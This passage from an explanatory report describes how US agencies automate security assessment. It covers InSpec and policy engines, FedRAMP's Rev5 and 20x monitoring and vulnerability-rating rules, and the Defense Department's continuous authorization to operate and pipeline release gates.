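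According to the slides, InSpec also produces more informative evidence than SCAP because Heimdall can show each test's code beside its result. The SCAP output didn't include the code. An assessor looking at the failed cipher rule in Heimdall could see what the program had compared.

Tests can also take their values from the OSCAL files described earlier. ATARC's *The Orion JK21 Collaboration for Agile ATO* (2022) describes a pilot in which staff from NIST, MITRE and several companies had an InSpec test read the required value from an OSCAL file, so that a change to the requirement could carry through to the test. The team had trouble matching OSCAL's parameters to InSpec's inputs and proposed an extension to OSCAL to connect them. For the grant portal, the text in the agency's profile specifies "one day" without giving the number of hours or defining when the day starts, and a program needs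 both.

### Policy engines

Scanners and InSpec usually examine a system that is already running. A policy engine, such as the open-source Open Policy Agent, can check a proposed change before it takes effect. This works well for teams that use infrastructure as code, where they describe servers, networks and storage in text files and a tool such as Terraform builds them from those files.

Suppose a developer on the grant portal edits one of these files to fix a download problem and accidentally makes the storage area for bank details readable by anyone on the internet. Before release, an automated pipeline that builds and tests each change has Terraform list everything it is about to alter. The policy engine compares this list with the agency's rules, one of which forbids public access to any storage labeled confidential. The pipeline stops, and the developer gets an error message naming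 the rule.

A policy engine at this point checks only changes that go through the pipeline. An administrator could open the same storage area in the cloud company's web console, and the rule would not stop it. The rule would also fail if nobody had labeled the storage confidential. The agency therefore still needs to check the running system.

A mistake in a blocking policy rule can hold up an urgent security repair, whereas a mistake in a scanner test adds a false alarm to a list. Teams therefore often allow an override and record who used it and why. These records can serve as evidence, along with other files that the release process already produces. Teuscher recommends replacing screenshots with Terraform's record of the infrastructure it manages, structured output from the pipeline, and approvals from the board that reviews changes.

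### Controls that resist automation

NIST's assessors examine documents and other evidence, interview people, and test systems. Takamura and Licata focus on testing because examinations and interviews require more complex systems to capture and interpret the material. Language models have made it easier to interpret a policy or an interview transcript since their February 2025 draft. But a well-written policy only shows what an organization intends, and an assessor also needs to know what its staff do.

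For example, a program can check security training by comparing the date of each employee's last course with the required interval, but this only shows who completed the course. Sending staff a fake phishing email tests their behavior more directly, although the result may not predict how they would respond to a phone call from someone posing as the help desk.

Controls that depend on judgment are even harder to check by machine. NIST's control on configuration changes requires reviewers to approve or reject each change "with explicit consideration for security and privacy analyses." A program can confirm that someone other than the author approved every release of the grant portal. It could also flag a reviewer who approved forty changes in ten minutes, but a slower approval would not prove that the reviewer had considered the risks.

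For incident response, a program can check that the plan is up to date, that the on-call number works and that the backups can be restored. The agency has to run an exercise to learn whether the team would notice an intruder and agree to shut down the portal during its busiest week.

A machine can test only parts of some controls. The control on mobile devices requires an agency to set rules for configuring and connecting the devices, and to authorize each connection. A program can compare the connected devices with the authorized list, while a person judges whether the rules are adequate. Takamura and Licata leave it to the organization to assess the remaining parts by other methods.

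The 2017 edition of IR 8011 aimed to support automated assessment of most of the controls in NIST's catalog. In February 2026, NIST's publication list still showed the revised first volume as a draft, and the only detailed volumes covered hardware, software and known software flaws. The planned volumes on login credentials, staff behavior and incident response had not appeared. FedRAMP's 20x pilot set a higher goal of automating validation for at least 80% of its requirements, but it too left some checks to people.

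People also have to work out why a test failed. NIST's sample tests often cover a group of controls that serve one purpose, so a failure doesn't identify which control was responsible. For example, if a tool finds an unlisted device on the network, the administrator may have skipped the authorization, or may have obtained it and forgotten to update the list, in which case only the list is wrong. If the same failure keeps recurring, Takamura and Licata advise looking for an underlying cause, such as an administrator who lacks training or has too much work.

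## Keeping a cloud approval current under FedRAMP

A check that finds a login without a second factor improves security only if someone has to fix the problem and the official who accepted the risk hears about it. FedRAMP has two sets of rules for this. Providers on Rev5, the older route, report mainly through monthly scans and a yearly assessment. Providers on 20x, the newer route, test their own security every few days and treat each failure as a defect with a repair deadline. On both routes, FedRAMP certifies the service, but each agency's authorizing official must sign an ATO for that agency's use and keep it under review.

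### The monthly routine under Rev5

A Rev5 provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases for known flaws at least once a month. According to FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025), the provider then uploads an updated inventory and its plan of action and milestones, in which every distinct flaw has its own entry. It may scan a random sample of identically built servers if an independent assessor vouches for the sample and the agency approves. Agencies that want the raw scan files have to ask for them in an agreement with the provider.

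FedRAMP suggests triggers for agencies to act on late repairs, and each agency chooses which to adopt. When five or more high-impact weaknesses have been open for over 30 days, the agency asks the provider for the cause and a remedy. At 60 days it demands a formal corrective action plan. For moderate-impact weaknesses, the same two steps apply when ten or more have been open for 90 and 120 days. If the provider still doesn't act, the agency can suspend the ATO and eventually revoke it. Because these triggers count weaknesses in groups, a single serious flaw could stay open for months without meeting any of them.

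Once a year, an independent assessor tests a core set of controls that FedRAMP selects, plus any controls affected by changes to the service. The assessor also confirms that the provider fixed the weaknesses it marked as closed. The remaining controls need testing only once every three years, so part of the old three-year cycle remains.

Every agency that uses a cloud service now also has to review the provider's reports for its own use. For years, FedRAMP relied on a "sponsor," one agency that monitored a service on behalf of every other agency using it. FedRAMP's *RFC-0016 Collaborative Continuous Monitoring Standard* says this caused conflict between agencies, delayed access to new features and in some cases harmed security. A joint board of agencies monitored other services until OMB's 2024 memorandum ended the arrangement. FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations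 for Rev5 Providers* acknowledges that the requirements changed "unexpectedly and abruptly."

*Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined continuous monitoring of two cloud systems at each of four agencies. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems. They could show that they had reviewed the provider's reports for six. The State Department and the Small Business Administration could not show this for one system each. State officials said they held no monthly monitoring meetings with that system's provider, and that a reorganization had moved the teams responsible.

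GAO warns that its sample does not represent the whole government. It looked for evidence of a review, so an agency could pass without acting on what it read. The problem dates back to at least 2023, when GAO recommended that the Department of Agriculture review a provider's monitoring reports. The department planned monthly reviews in response, and GAO later closed the recommendation.

### What a provider has to demonstrate under 20x

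The 2022 law on FedRAMP calls for automating security assessments and reviews. FedRAMP argued in an April 2025 draft, *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators*, that software for producing and reviewing documents would not be enough to meet this requirement. It proposed that providers demonstrate broader security capabilities, which it called Key Security Indicators (KSIs), instead of describing each control in writing.

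Under the draft KSI on identity, for example, a service should "protect user data, control access, and implement zero trust practices." Zero trust means checking every request, even from someone already inside the network. FedRAMP then lists four narrower requirements, which it calls validations. The first is "Enforce phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (MFA)," meaning a second factor that a fake login page can't capture and reuse.

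FedRAMP lists 24 NIST controls and control enhancements as related to this KSI. They include PS-4, the control on departing staff that the grant portal failed, but none of the four validations mentions departing staff. A careful provider would probably infer that it should cover them, because one validation calls for "least-privileged" access and someone who has left needs no access.

FedRAMP wanted capabilities that software could often mark true or false from a system's configuration. Its draft included "Encrypt all network traffic," which fits that aim, but also "Have a dedicated staff and budget for security," which a person has to check by looking at the organization.

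Suppose the company that hosts the grant portal wants a 20x certification in Class C, the moderate level. It starts by listing everything likely to handle federal data or affect that data's security. For each KSI, its engineers then decide how the service achieves the outcome and how to measure it, and enter the answers in the Security Decision Record. FedRAMP's 2026 certification rules require at least two automated methods of checking each KSI in Class C. To check that logins require a second factor, the host could use a nightly check of login settings and a test that tries to log in with only a password.

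An independent assessor then examines both the protections and the checks. When the host applies, this assessment must be no more than three months old, and the host must have checked the whole package itself within the previous seven days. If the assessment is three to nine months old, the assessor can update it by reviewing what has changed. FedRAMP then decides whether to certify the service.

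### How often the checks must run

After certification, the provider has to keep running its checks, which FedRAMP calls persistent validation. Under the rules, verification confirms that a measure is appropriate, while validation confirms that it is in place and works. For the second 20x pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* set a cycle of seven days for low-impact services and three days for moderate ones. The cycle was three months for anything a machine can't check, such as whether staff follow a procedure.

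The Consolidated Rules for 2026 keep these intervals and add figures for the other classes. The table draws on FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026). The last column covers the wider search for weaknesses in parts of a service that are likely to drift.

| Class | Closest old level | 20x: check machine-based parts every | Rev5: check machine-based parts every | Search parts likely to drift every |
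|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | Month (recommended) | Not available | 3 months (recommended) |
| B | Low | 7 days | Month (recommended) | Month (recommended) |
| C | Moderate | 3 days | Month | 14 days (recommended) |
| D | High | No figure yet | Month | 7 days (recommended) |

The three-month limit for checks by people applies to Classes B, C and D. FedRAMP uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for binding rules. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires a provider that doesn't follow a rule to record its reason and the resulting risk to customers, and a senior official has to accept the reason.

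The difference between the routes matters most for services that change quickly. If the host releases new code once a week, a three-day cycle tests each version at least twice, while a monthly cycle would miss about three versions in four.

### Why a broken check counts as a vulnerability

Security staff usually use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. FedRAMP now also uses the word for a failed check, a breakdown in the checking process, and an out-of-date statement in the Security Decision Record. Somebody has to log, rate and fix each of these, just as they would a software flaw. FedRAMP notes that its older monitoring guidance generally covered only catalogued software flaws.

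A failed check suggests that a protection is missing or doesn't work. A broken check is harder to notice. On the grant portal, the nightly program received no data for 20 contractor accounts, but the dashboard still showed 99.5%. Under FedRAMP's rule, the missing data is a finding. If only failed checks counted as vulnerabilities, a provider could clear a finding by letting the check stop running.

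From week 30, the portal's security plan was wrong about departing contractors, so an official relying on it would have accepted the system's risk based on an outdated description. Rev5 requires providers to review the plan only once a year, so such an error could go uncorrected for months.

FedRAMP also strongly discourages providers from setting up a separate compliance team to find and report vulnerabilities, unless the team takes its data directly from the people who maintain the service. Otherwise the provider could end up with one list of problems for the government and another that its engineers work from.

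### One finding, from detection to deadline

Suppose the host's login test runs on a Monday and gets into an administrators' interface using only a password. In Class C, the host should evaluate the finding within five days. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires the host to answer three questions.

The host first decides whether an attacker is likely to exploit the flaw. Here the answer is yes, because stolen passwords are common and FedRAMP tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

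Next, the host decides whether the flaw is reachable from the internet. FedRAMP defines this broadly, so even a database with no internet connection counts as reachable if a malicious entry in a public web form could reach it and do damage. Here, anyone can open the interface in a browser, so the flaw is reachable.

The host then estimates the harm to agencies on a scale from N0 to N5. A disruptive effect on one agency is N3. A debilitating effect on one agency, or a disruptive effect on several, is N4, and a debilitating effect on several is N5. Three agencies use the interface, and an intruder could lock their staff out of grant applications for days. The host judges this effect to be disruptive and assigns N4.

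The ratings lead to these repair times for Class C, in days from the end of the evaluation:

| Impact rating | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| N4 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| N3 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| N2 | 48 | 128 | 192 |

The host has four days from the end of the evaluation, so if it finishes on Saturday, the deadline is the following Wednesday, nine days after the test failed. Because the flaw is exploitable, reachable and rated above N3, the host should also treat it as a reportable incident until the rating falls to N3 or lower.

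The deadline is for lowering the flaw's rating, so the full repair can take longer. On Sunday the host blocks access to the interface from the internet and disconnects the interface from two of the three agencies' systems. An intruder could now disrupt only one agency, and only from inside the host's network. The flaw is now rated N3 and is not reachable from the internet, so the table allows 32 days from the evaluation. FedRAMP calls lowering the rating this way mitigation. Remediation, which removes the flaw entirely, comes when developers make the interface require a second factor.

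If a provider hasn't fully mitigated or removed a flaw within 192 days, it must label the flaw an accepted vulnerability and explain why it remains. The repair times are recommendations, but a provider that misses one must report the flaw as overdue and explain why. For flaws that attackers are known to be using, FedRAMP tells providers to follow the due dates set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

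Much depends on the host's own judgment. If it had decided that nobody was likely to exploit the open interface, the four days would have become 64. FedRAMP says that a provider that routinely underrates its flaws is more likely to be attacked through one of them, and that reckless or deliberate misrating will count against its certification. However, that penalty may come only after an attack has done its damage.

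### What the agencies receive

At least once a month, the provider must send agencies a readable report on the vulnerabilities it has found and what it did about them, including the results of its persistent validation. Every three months it also supplies an Ongoing Certification Report, which gives a broader summary of:

- changes to the certification documents, and those planned for at least the next three months
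- accepted vulnerabilities
- transformative changes, FedRAMP's term for rare, major alterations to a service
- new advice on configuring and using the service securely
- the agencies that use the product directly
- reportable incidents and the lessons from them, or a statement that none occurred

The list of planned changes may be the most useful part for the grant portal's official. A scan finds existing problems, but advance notice of a new login service gives the agency time to ask who will close contractors' accounts.

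FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review only the entries for overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, and use software to filter the rest. Class C providers should offer the full history as JSON and update it every 14 days. Filtering leaves agencies less to read, but an agency that never opened the monthly Rev5 reports may not open these entries either.

### What the two pilots found

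FedRAMP tried the new approach on the easiest cases first. Its draft limited the first pilot, in 2025, to low-impact services that ran on an already authorized host and mainly used the host's built-in features. Each service also had to have passed a federal authorization or a SOC 2 Type 2 audit within the past year. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit is a commercial audit of how security controls worked over a period of time. According to GAO, the first pilot produced an initial 12 authorizations and ended in September 2025.

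Teuscher, the engineer whose field report appeared earlier, led several of the submissions. By then the requirements had become seven KSIs with 51 validations, and FedRAMP aimed to automate validation of more than 80% of its requirements. One or two full-time engineers handled the process and the submission, using AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. A company starting from nothing would need more people.

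Teuscher found that early design choices saved the most work later. The team wanted its federal environment to run only containers, which are self-contained packages of software, so that it would have no operating systems to patch. Its vulnerability scanner normally needed its own server, so the engineers found a way to run it in containers too. Teuscher also concluded that 20x reduces time and cost, but the report gives no measurements of either.

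Another difference from Rev5, according to the report, is that a provider could not fully inherit any KSI from its host, because each one left the provider with something to configure and demonstrate. The initial KSIs also left out NIST's controls on physical security, maintenance and storage media, which are mostly the host's responsibility. Omitting them shortens the list without affecting security, as long as the host's own certification covers those areas.

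The second pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and tested the moderate level. FedRAMP admitted companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services the government had prioritized, and sellers of certain critical tools, including compliance software (FedRAMP, 2026). It received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP approved the first group, which it had limited to three participants, on 6 March, and had approved six more services by 27 April.

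FedRAMP reviews went faster when the provider supplied consistently structured, machine-readable files and clearly defined what would make each check fail. It also helped if the assessor had read the code behind the checks. FedRAMP confused participants by including its own program rules among the KSIs. Assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test and how much of a service to cover.

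Other lessons go further than the evidence. FedRAMP concluded that the KSI approach "is easily adapted to higher levels of security," but the pilot went no higher than moderate. It also praised the approach for freeing security teams from "checkbox compliance." That may be true of these participants, who volunteered and included companies that build compliance tools. None of the published lessons compares the security of the pilot services with that of similar services on Rev5.

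### Where the change stands in late 2026

FedRAMP published the final Consolidated Rules on 24 June 2026. Providers could adopt them from 4 July, and they become mandatory on 1 January 2027. MeriTalk reports that FedRAMP intends to keep the rules stable through the end of 2028. In late July, FedRAMP retired "FedRAMP Ready," an earlier label for services preparing for certification (FedRAMP, 2026). It described the classes as steps that let a provider invest more as agencies' interest grows. Applications for 20x Class A opened on 3 August, and those for Classes B and C on 31 August.

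The rules on vulnerabilities take effect sooner, on 7 December 2026, for both routes. FedRAMP had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027, but in June 2026 CISA ordered agencies to prioritize security updates by risk. In its response, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scanning that most Rev5 providers do "insufficient." Providers that need more time can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, with a notice to every agency. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

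Rev5 is closing in stages. FedRAMP will accept no new applications after 11 June 2027. FedRAMP's *What milestone must be reached by June 2027* explains that an applicant's complete package must already be in active review on that date, normally with an agency's ATO. Existing Rev5 certifications will last longer, and FedRAMP has said they will probably end no later than 2029, but it has not settled the date.

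The first certifications under the final 20x rules came in August, more than 17 months after FedRAMP announced the new route. On 2 November FedRAMP announced the first in Class C, for the AI search company Perplexity. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports seven services in Class A at that point and none yet in Class B or D under the final rules. Another 12 services held pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C, among them OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco.

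These certifications cover the security of the cloud service. Perplexity's certification, for example, concerns how well the company protects federal data. FedRAMP did not assess whether the company's AI model gives safe or accurate answers.

It is too early to say how much time or money 20x saves. In late 2024, final authorizations took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025). The first group in the second pilot finished less than four months after the pilot opened, but those companies were hand-picked and had prepared beforehand. The old route, Rev5, also sped up. FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorizations under it in 2025, after averaging fewer than 50 a year over five years (FedRAMP, 2025). Better management or more staff attention may therefore explain part of any improvement.

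GAO reports that GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, has a target of cutting authorization times by up to 50%. GAO warned in 2024 that agencies and providers could continue to face problems that make authorizations more expensive. Vendors offer more precise estimates of the savings, but they have a stake in those estimates because they sell the tools.

### Vague indicators, self-chosen measures and the need for engineers

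Two providers can meet the same KSI in very different ways. One might show that every account has a hardware key registered, and another that a login attempt without a key fails. The 2025 draft deliberately set no expectations for evidence so that companies could invent their own methods, and FedRAMP planned to work out minimum standards during the pilots. The final rules require two automated methods per KSI in Class C, but this requirement doesn't specify how good the methods must be. The assessors' uncertainty in the second pilot suggests that the vagueness has drawbacks.

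A provider that picks its own measure can pick one it is sure to pass. FedRAMP answers that cloud companies are competing to show agencies better measurements, so a weak measure should lose them business. That works only if agencies compare the measures. They can't compare one company's 99% with another's 97% if the two scores count different sets of accounts, and GAO's audit shows that some agencies can't demonstrate that they read the reports they already get. FedRAMP also requires an outside assessor to examine whether the checks are complete and effective, which is probably a stronger safeguard than competition.

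Staffing is a problem for providers that have relied on compliance specialists to write their documents. FedRAMP says companies must involve hands-on engineers, and that experienced engineering and product teams led the most successful pilot projects. A small firm may have few such people to spare. FedRAMP says the work should serve the company's own needs. Its *RFC-0008 Continuous Reporting Standard* proposed that reports mostly reuse information that security teams already monitor, instead of scan logs and special documents for the government. A smaller provider can also start in Class A, which builds on a security framework it already follows and recommends monthly checks but does not require them.

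Agencies too need skilled staff to set up the software that filters each provider's data, decide which overdue flaws matter to their own systems, and tell the authorizing official when the risk has changed. FedRAMP can require a provider to publish a finding within a month but can't make an agency act on it.

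## Approving the release process instead of each release in US defense

FedRAMP's newer route gives officials more recent evidence about a cloud service. The US Department of Defense went further and changed what officials approve. Under a continuous authorization to operate (cATO), they examine the team that writes the software, the platform it works on, and the automated pipeline that tests and releases each version. A new version that passes the pipeline's checks, called gates, can go live without another approval.

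A hypothetical Army application tracks spare parts for trucks and has an update ready every Tuesday. Under an ordinary ATO, the team has to decide each week whether the update counts as a significant change. Carroll describes two bad options for such a team. It can release the update and ask for forgiveness later, or hold it for months while the official's overstretched staff review it. While it waits, mechanics go without the update's fixes, including security fixes.

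### Kessel Run and the software factories

The approach dates from 18 April 2018, when Lauren Knausenberger, an Air Force authorizing official, approved ongoing authorization for Kessel Run, a software unit. According to Rise8's *History*, the first applications were Raven and Marauder, which ran on the military's network for secret information. Kessel Run could release new versions within hours and produce a complete, current authorization package for each one. It adapted some methods from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had an "ATO-in-a-day" (ATO stands for authorization to operate), and from 18F, a government technology office.

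Rise8's history of "cATO" is an interested party's account, since the consultancy belongs to Bryon Kroger, who helped lead the Kessel Run work and coined the term. It still usefully separates two meanings of the term. In the first, the pipeline produces fresh evidence about every release, and an official can look up the security of the version now running. In the second, officials trust a good team with approved tools and look less closely at what the team produces. Rise8 says that Kessel Run did the first, and that senior leaders later promoted the second under the slogan of "certifying the people and the process." It says the result was "Shadow ATO," in which some organizations won the right to release continuously through political favor, without assessing their controls.

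A firm that sells the rigorous version has a reason to call others careless, but the defense department agreed that the term had become muddled. Its chief software officer, Jason Weiss, told reporters in 2022 that different services had caused confusion by using it in different ways, according to Federal News Network.

By then the Air Force had extended the approach to platforms such as Platform One, which many teams share to build software. The platform checks and enforces many of the controls that an official would otherwise review for each application. Carroll reports that shared services can satisfy more than 80% of the required controls for software designed to run on them. The team behind the parts application would then be responsible only for the rest.

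The Department of Defense uses the term "software factory" for the people, tools and processes that together keep delivering software to a group of users. It had 29 software factories in 2022 and more than 50 by March 2025, according to the department's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025). In DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations, the people who write, secure and run the software work together throughout and automate as much testing as they can.

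### Three conditions for continuous authorization

In February 2022 the Department of Defense set a common standard in a short memo, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*. The memo acknowledges that the department had focused on obtaining authorizations to operate and had fallen short on monitoring systems afterward. It sets three conditions for a cATO.

The first is continuous monitoring of every security control, including those the system inherits. All the controls must feed a dashboard that the authorizing official can consult. Automated checks should run as close to real time as feasible, while manual checks can run less often as long as the monitoring plan includes them. The system's owner must show that the monitoring works before the cATO begins.

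The second is active cyber defense, the ability to respond to an attack as it happens. The memo says that scanning for flaws and installing patches is not enough. If someone stole a mechanic's password and began copying the parts database, the defenders would need to notice and cut off the account within minutes. The official must also stay in constant contact with the military's cyber defense organizations so that a warning from one system reaches the others.

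The third is a secure software supply chain, which covers everything that goes into the software and the tools that build it. The team has to follow a DevSecOps reference design, a department-approved blueprint for a development platform and pipeline. Rise8 objects that this ties approval to particular technologies, whereas NIST's framework leaves the choice of technology open. The department does let teams submit new designs for evaluation.

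### Who signs, and why the approval has no end date

An authorizing official who thinks a system qualifies for a cATO notifies the chief information security officer (CISO) of their own service or agency. Together they present the evidence to the CISO of the whole department, who decides. The authorizing official can grant an ordinary ATO alone.

The approval lasts "as long as the required real time risk posture is maintained." An expiry date protects officials who can't see what has happened to a system since they approved it. If they can see the state of every control each day, the date adds little, and a forced review every three years takes staff time away from current problems. The drawback, as with any open-ended approval, is that its safety depends entirely on the monitoring.

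A cATO supplements an ordinary ATO and changes only the rules for renewing it. Under the Department of Defense memo, officials may revoke the cATO if monitoring or an outside assessment finds poor security, if the department becomes less willing to accept risk, or if careless practice leads to an incident. A system can temporarily lose its cATO and keep its ATO. The parts application would then return to slower approvals, while mechanics kept using the version they had.

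This makes revocation easier to use. Withdrawing an ordinary ATO shuts a system down, and an official will hesitate to do that to a system soldiers need. Suspending the right to release quickly is much less disruptive. However, the ATO that the system falls back on may describe software hundreds of releases old. The department's later criteria require the previous authorizing official to agree to the return, which at least gives that official a chance to notice that the ATO is out of date.

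### How a software factory applies

The Department of Defense set out the procedure in 2024. Its *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* lists the evidence an applicant must supply. A longer implementation guide, which MeriTalk reports came out on 11 April, covers key practices and assessment procedures.

An applicant needs a current ATO with no findings rated "high" or "very high," and must already have reached the monitoring step of the RMF. It must also fit one of two cases. In the simpler case, the factory develops and runs software inside the same approved boundary, as Platform One does with its Party Bus service. In the other, the factory's software runs somewhere else. The example in the criteria is The Forge, whose software goes onto Navy ships that each have their own ATO. The factory and the ship then need an agreement on how software moves to the ship and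 how test results and feedback return to the factory.

The assessment starts with choosing assessors, training them in the method and agreeing on a plan that includes a schedule, costs and a scoring system. The assessors then examine three things in turn.

- **The platform.** The factory demonstrates its dashboard in operation and supplies a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a piece of software. It keeps these lists for each product and explains how it would use them when someone discovers a new flaw.
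- **The teams.** The assessors check training records, separation of duties and who has access to what. They want proof that everyone has gone through the procedures for joining and leaving, whatever their rank. Staff also rehearse what to do when a gate stops a release.
- **The processes.** The factory describes each gate, what makes it close and open, and who responds to an alert. It then demonstrates every gate, though it may use a test environment or supply screenshots of the gate's output.

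The last concession, accepting screenshots, is a weak point because a screenshot shows only that a gate produced a certain output once. An assessor can't use it to tell whether the gate would stop a different bad release. The criteria are stricter about outside testing. A qualified third party must try to break into the development and live environments within 90 days, and then every year.

The assessors combine their scores into a recommendation, including any limits on the approval, and the department's CISO makes the decision. If an alert later falls outside the agreed thresholds, either the assessor or the cybersecurity service provider, the organization that defends the system, can start a review of the cATO. The CISO then decides whether to revoke it.

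The application still includes a security plan, an assessment plan, a risk report, a list of open weaknesses and the signed ATO. But the factory updates these documents as monitoring turns up new information, rather than waiting for the next renewal.

### The gates one release passes

The department-wide criteria largely let each factory choose its gates, but the U.S. Army's *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024) lists the checks a pipeline must contain before an Army review board will certify it.

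Suppose the parts team adds a feature that lets mechanics upload photos of damaged parts, using an open-source image library. The table shows how this update would move through the Army's stages. The problems in the last column are invented.

| Stage | What the pipeline does | What could stop the photo update |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the build | Checks that outside components are intact; runs the developers' own tests and enforces how much code they cover | The image library differs from the copy its publisher released |
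| Scans before the build | Searches the source code for security flaws and for stored passwords or keys | A developer left the database password in a settings file |
| Build | Assembles the software on a certified platform | Someone built this version on a laptop |
| Scans after the build | Lists all components; looks for known flaws, malware and wrong settings; attacks the running application as a malicious user would | The image library has a known flaw |
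| Tests after the build | Checks that functions work, alone and with other systems | Uploading a photo erases the part number |
| Release | Enforces the thresholds, includes the assessor's review, and ties the version to its configuration | The assessor has not reviewed a security-relevant change |
| Deployment | Delivers the version and keeps a link to its authorization | The version on the server has no matching authorization |

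Which releases go through depends largely on the thresholds. The Army uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Suppose the official has set the gate to stop anything at 7 or above, and the flaw in the image library scores 7.5. The developers can switch to a repaired version of the library or write a mitigation statement, for example that the flaw affects only one image format and the application refuses files in that format. An assessor then judges whether the statement is true and whether the mitigation is enough.

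People therefore still review some releases. The Army wants as much automation as possible but requires an assessor to review security-relevant changes. It also recommends manual penetration tests and threat modeling, in which a team works out who might attack a system and how. An update that corrects a spelling mistake could go out in minutes, while one that changes how mechanics log in would wait for the assessor.

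The authorizing official can adjust the gates and thresholds or delegate this to the program's own security manager. That makes sense when a minor flaw would hold up an urgent repair, but it also means that someone inside a program with a deadline may be able to change the limits the program has to meet. The Army requires pipelines to keep machine-readable, traceable security records and logs, so an outsider could find such a change afterward.

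A companion policy, the U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024), explains how a system moves to a cATO. It requires an existing ATO, certified platforms and pipelines, and continuous monitoring that includes preapproved automatic defensive actions. The authorizing official decides when a system is ready and remains responsible for making sure it continues to meet the requirements. The Army's chief information officer (CIO) makes the final decision on the advice of the CISO and the review board.

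That differs from the 2022 memo, which gives the decision to the department's CISO. The two policies may describe separate layers of approval, but a program manager who reads both could reasonably be unsure whose approval is required.

### When a change alters what the system is for

Release gates are good at finding known kinds of faults but are much less likely to detect when a clean, well-tested update has made the system a fundamentally different one.

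Suppose the parts team adds a feature that tells mechanics which trucks are safe to drive. The code has no known flaws and passes every scan. Before this feature, someone who tampered with the records could cause the depot to order the wrong brake pads. Now the same tampering could put a crew in a truck with failed brakes. The officials who set the thresholds had ordinary stock-keeping in mind, not attacks with these consequences.

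In principle, the rules cover this. A cATO lets an organization deploy software that meets agreed risk tolerances within a defined boundary, and Carroll notes that using the same software for a different mission currently requires a separate ATO. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's CIO, said the freedom of a cATO lasts while "you stay in that box," according to AFCEA, an association for defense communications and electronics. But none of the Army's required scans tests whether a release is still within those limits. Either the assessor has to recognize the truck-safety feature as relevant to security, or someone has to raise it during threat modeling, which the Army recommends but does not require.

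The problem grows with the scope of the approval. The U.S. Army policy applies to new applications as well as existing ones, so a cATO can authorize software that nobody had thought of when the CIO signed it.

In 2025, FedRAMP introduced a standard for notices of significant changes that sorts changes into four types, shown here with invented examples.

| Type of change | Example | What the cloud provider must do |
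|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Installing the week's security patches | No special notice |
| Adaptive | Replacing one logging tool with a similar one | Notify customers within ten business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving the whole service to a different host | Notify customers at least 30 business days before starting, and again as the work proceeds |
| Impact categorization | Taking a low-impact service to moderate impact | Get approval in advance |

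A cloud version of the truck-safety feature would probably count as transformative, because it changes the risk to the customer. Agencies would have six weeks' notice to decide whether they still accepted the risk. They would not have to approve the change before it went live, though under the 2025 standard providers were to let customers opt out where feasible.

FedRAMP's approach has the advantage that every non-routine change is classified by how far it alters the service. Its weakness is that the provider classifies the change, and a company that wants to launch a feature next week has a reason to call it adaptive. The defense approach tests each release more thoroughly but relies on an assessor to notice a change of purpose. The two could be combined by adding a question to each release request about whether the update changes who uses the system, what data it holds or what decisions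 depend on it. A "yes" could send the release to the authorizing official.

### How many continuous authorizations exist

AFCEA reported that the first two Army systems to receive a cATO were Nett Warrior, which gives soldiers maps and messages on a device they carry, and Gabriel Nimbus, a data platform for cyber defense. Garciga considered both unusually mature. By April 2026 the Army had four approved platforms, one at a command and three in program offices, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). The Army had issued its own policy more than a year earlier but was still waiting for full approval from the department's CIO to apply a new one throughout the service.

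The total for the whole department is harder to establish. In March 2025 the Department of Defense said only that "several programs" had applied as pathfinders, or early test cases. In its *Software Modernization Implementation Plan FY25*, which covers fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the department promises more platforms with cATOs, data on their adoption and impact, and training for authorizing officials. The promise of data suggests that the department didn't yet have good data on how widely its components used cATOs or what they gained from them.

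It is also unclear whether the department has ever revoked one of these approvals. Garciga mentioned no withdrawals, but an interview about the Army's progress would be unlikely to cover them. This matters because an approval with no end date is a weak safeguard if officials are unwilling to withdraw it.

Garciga reported large gains. One pipeline, which includes hardware, went from handling two development projects at a time to handling 23. Its latest delivery took about a week, instead of the 30 to 45 days the traditional process would have taken. Another platform releases code for cyber defense every day with little human review.

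These figures come from one official and cover the most successful of four platforms. More staff or better tools could explain some of the increase in projects. The figures also measure only speed. To show that a cATO also improves security, the Army would have to report measures such as how long serious flaws stay open before and after the change, or how often outside testers break in. Rise8 recommends judging teams by how quickly they find and fix problems instead of expecting "zero findings", which it considers unrealistic.

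### Why the first approval is still slow

Carroll's August 2026 study, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the most skeptical account of what these reforms achieved. It concludes that they made updates significantly faster for programs that already had an authorization to operate (ATO) but did not make the first ATO easier to get. The second finding follows from the rules, since a program must already have an ATO to apply for a continuous ATO (cATO). Reports of an "ATO in a day" nearly always concern programs that had already built their pipelines and knew their authorizing officials.

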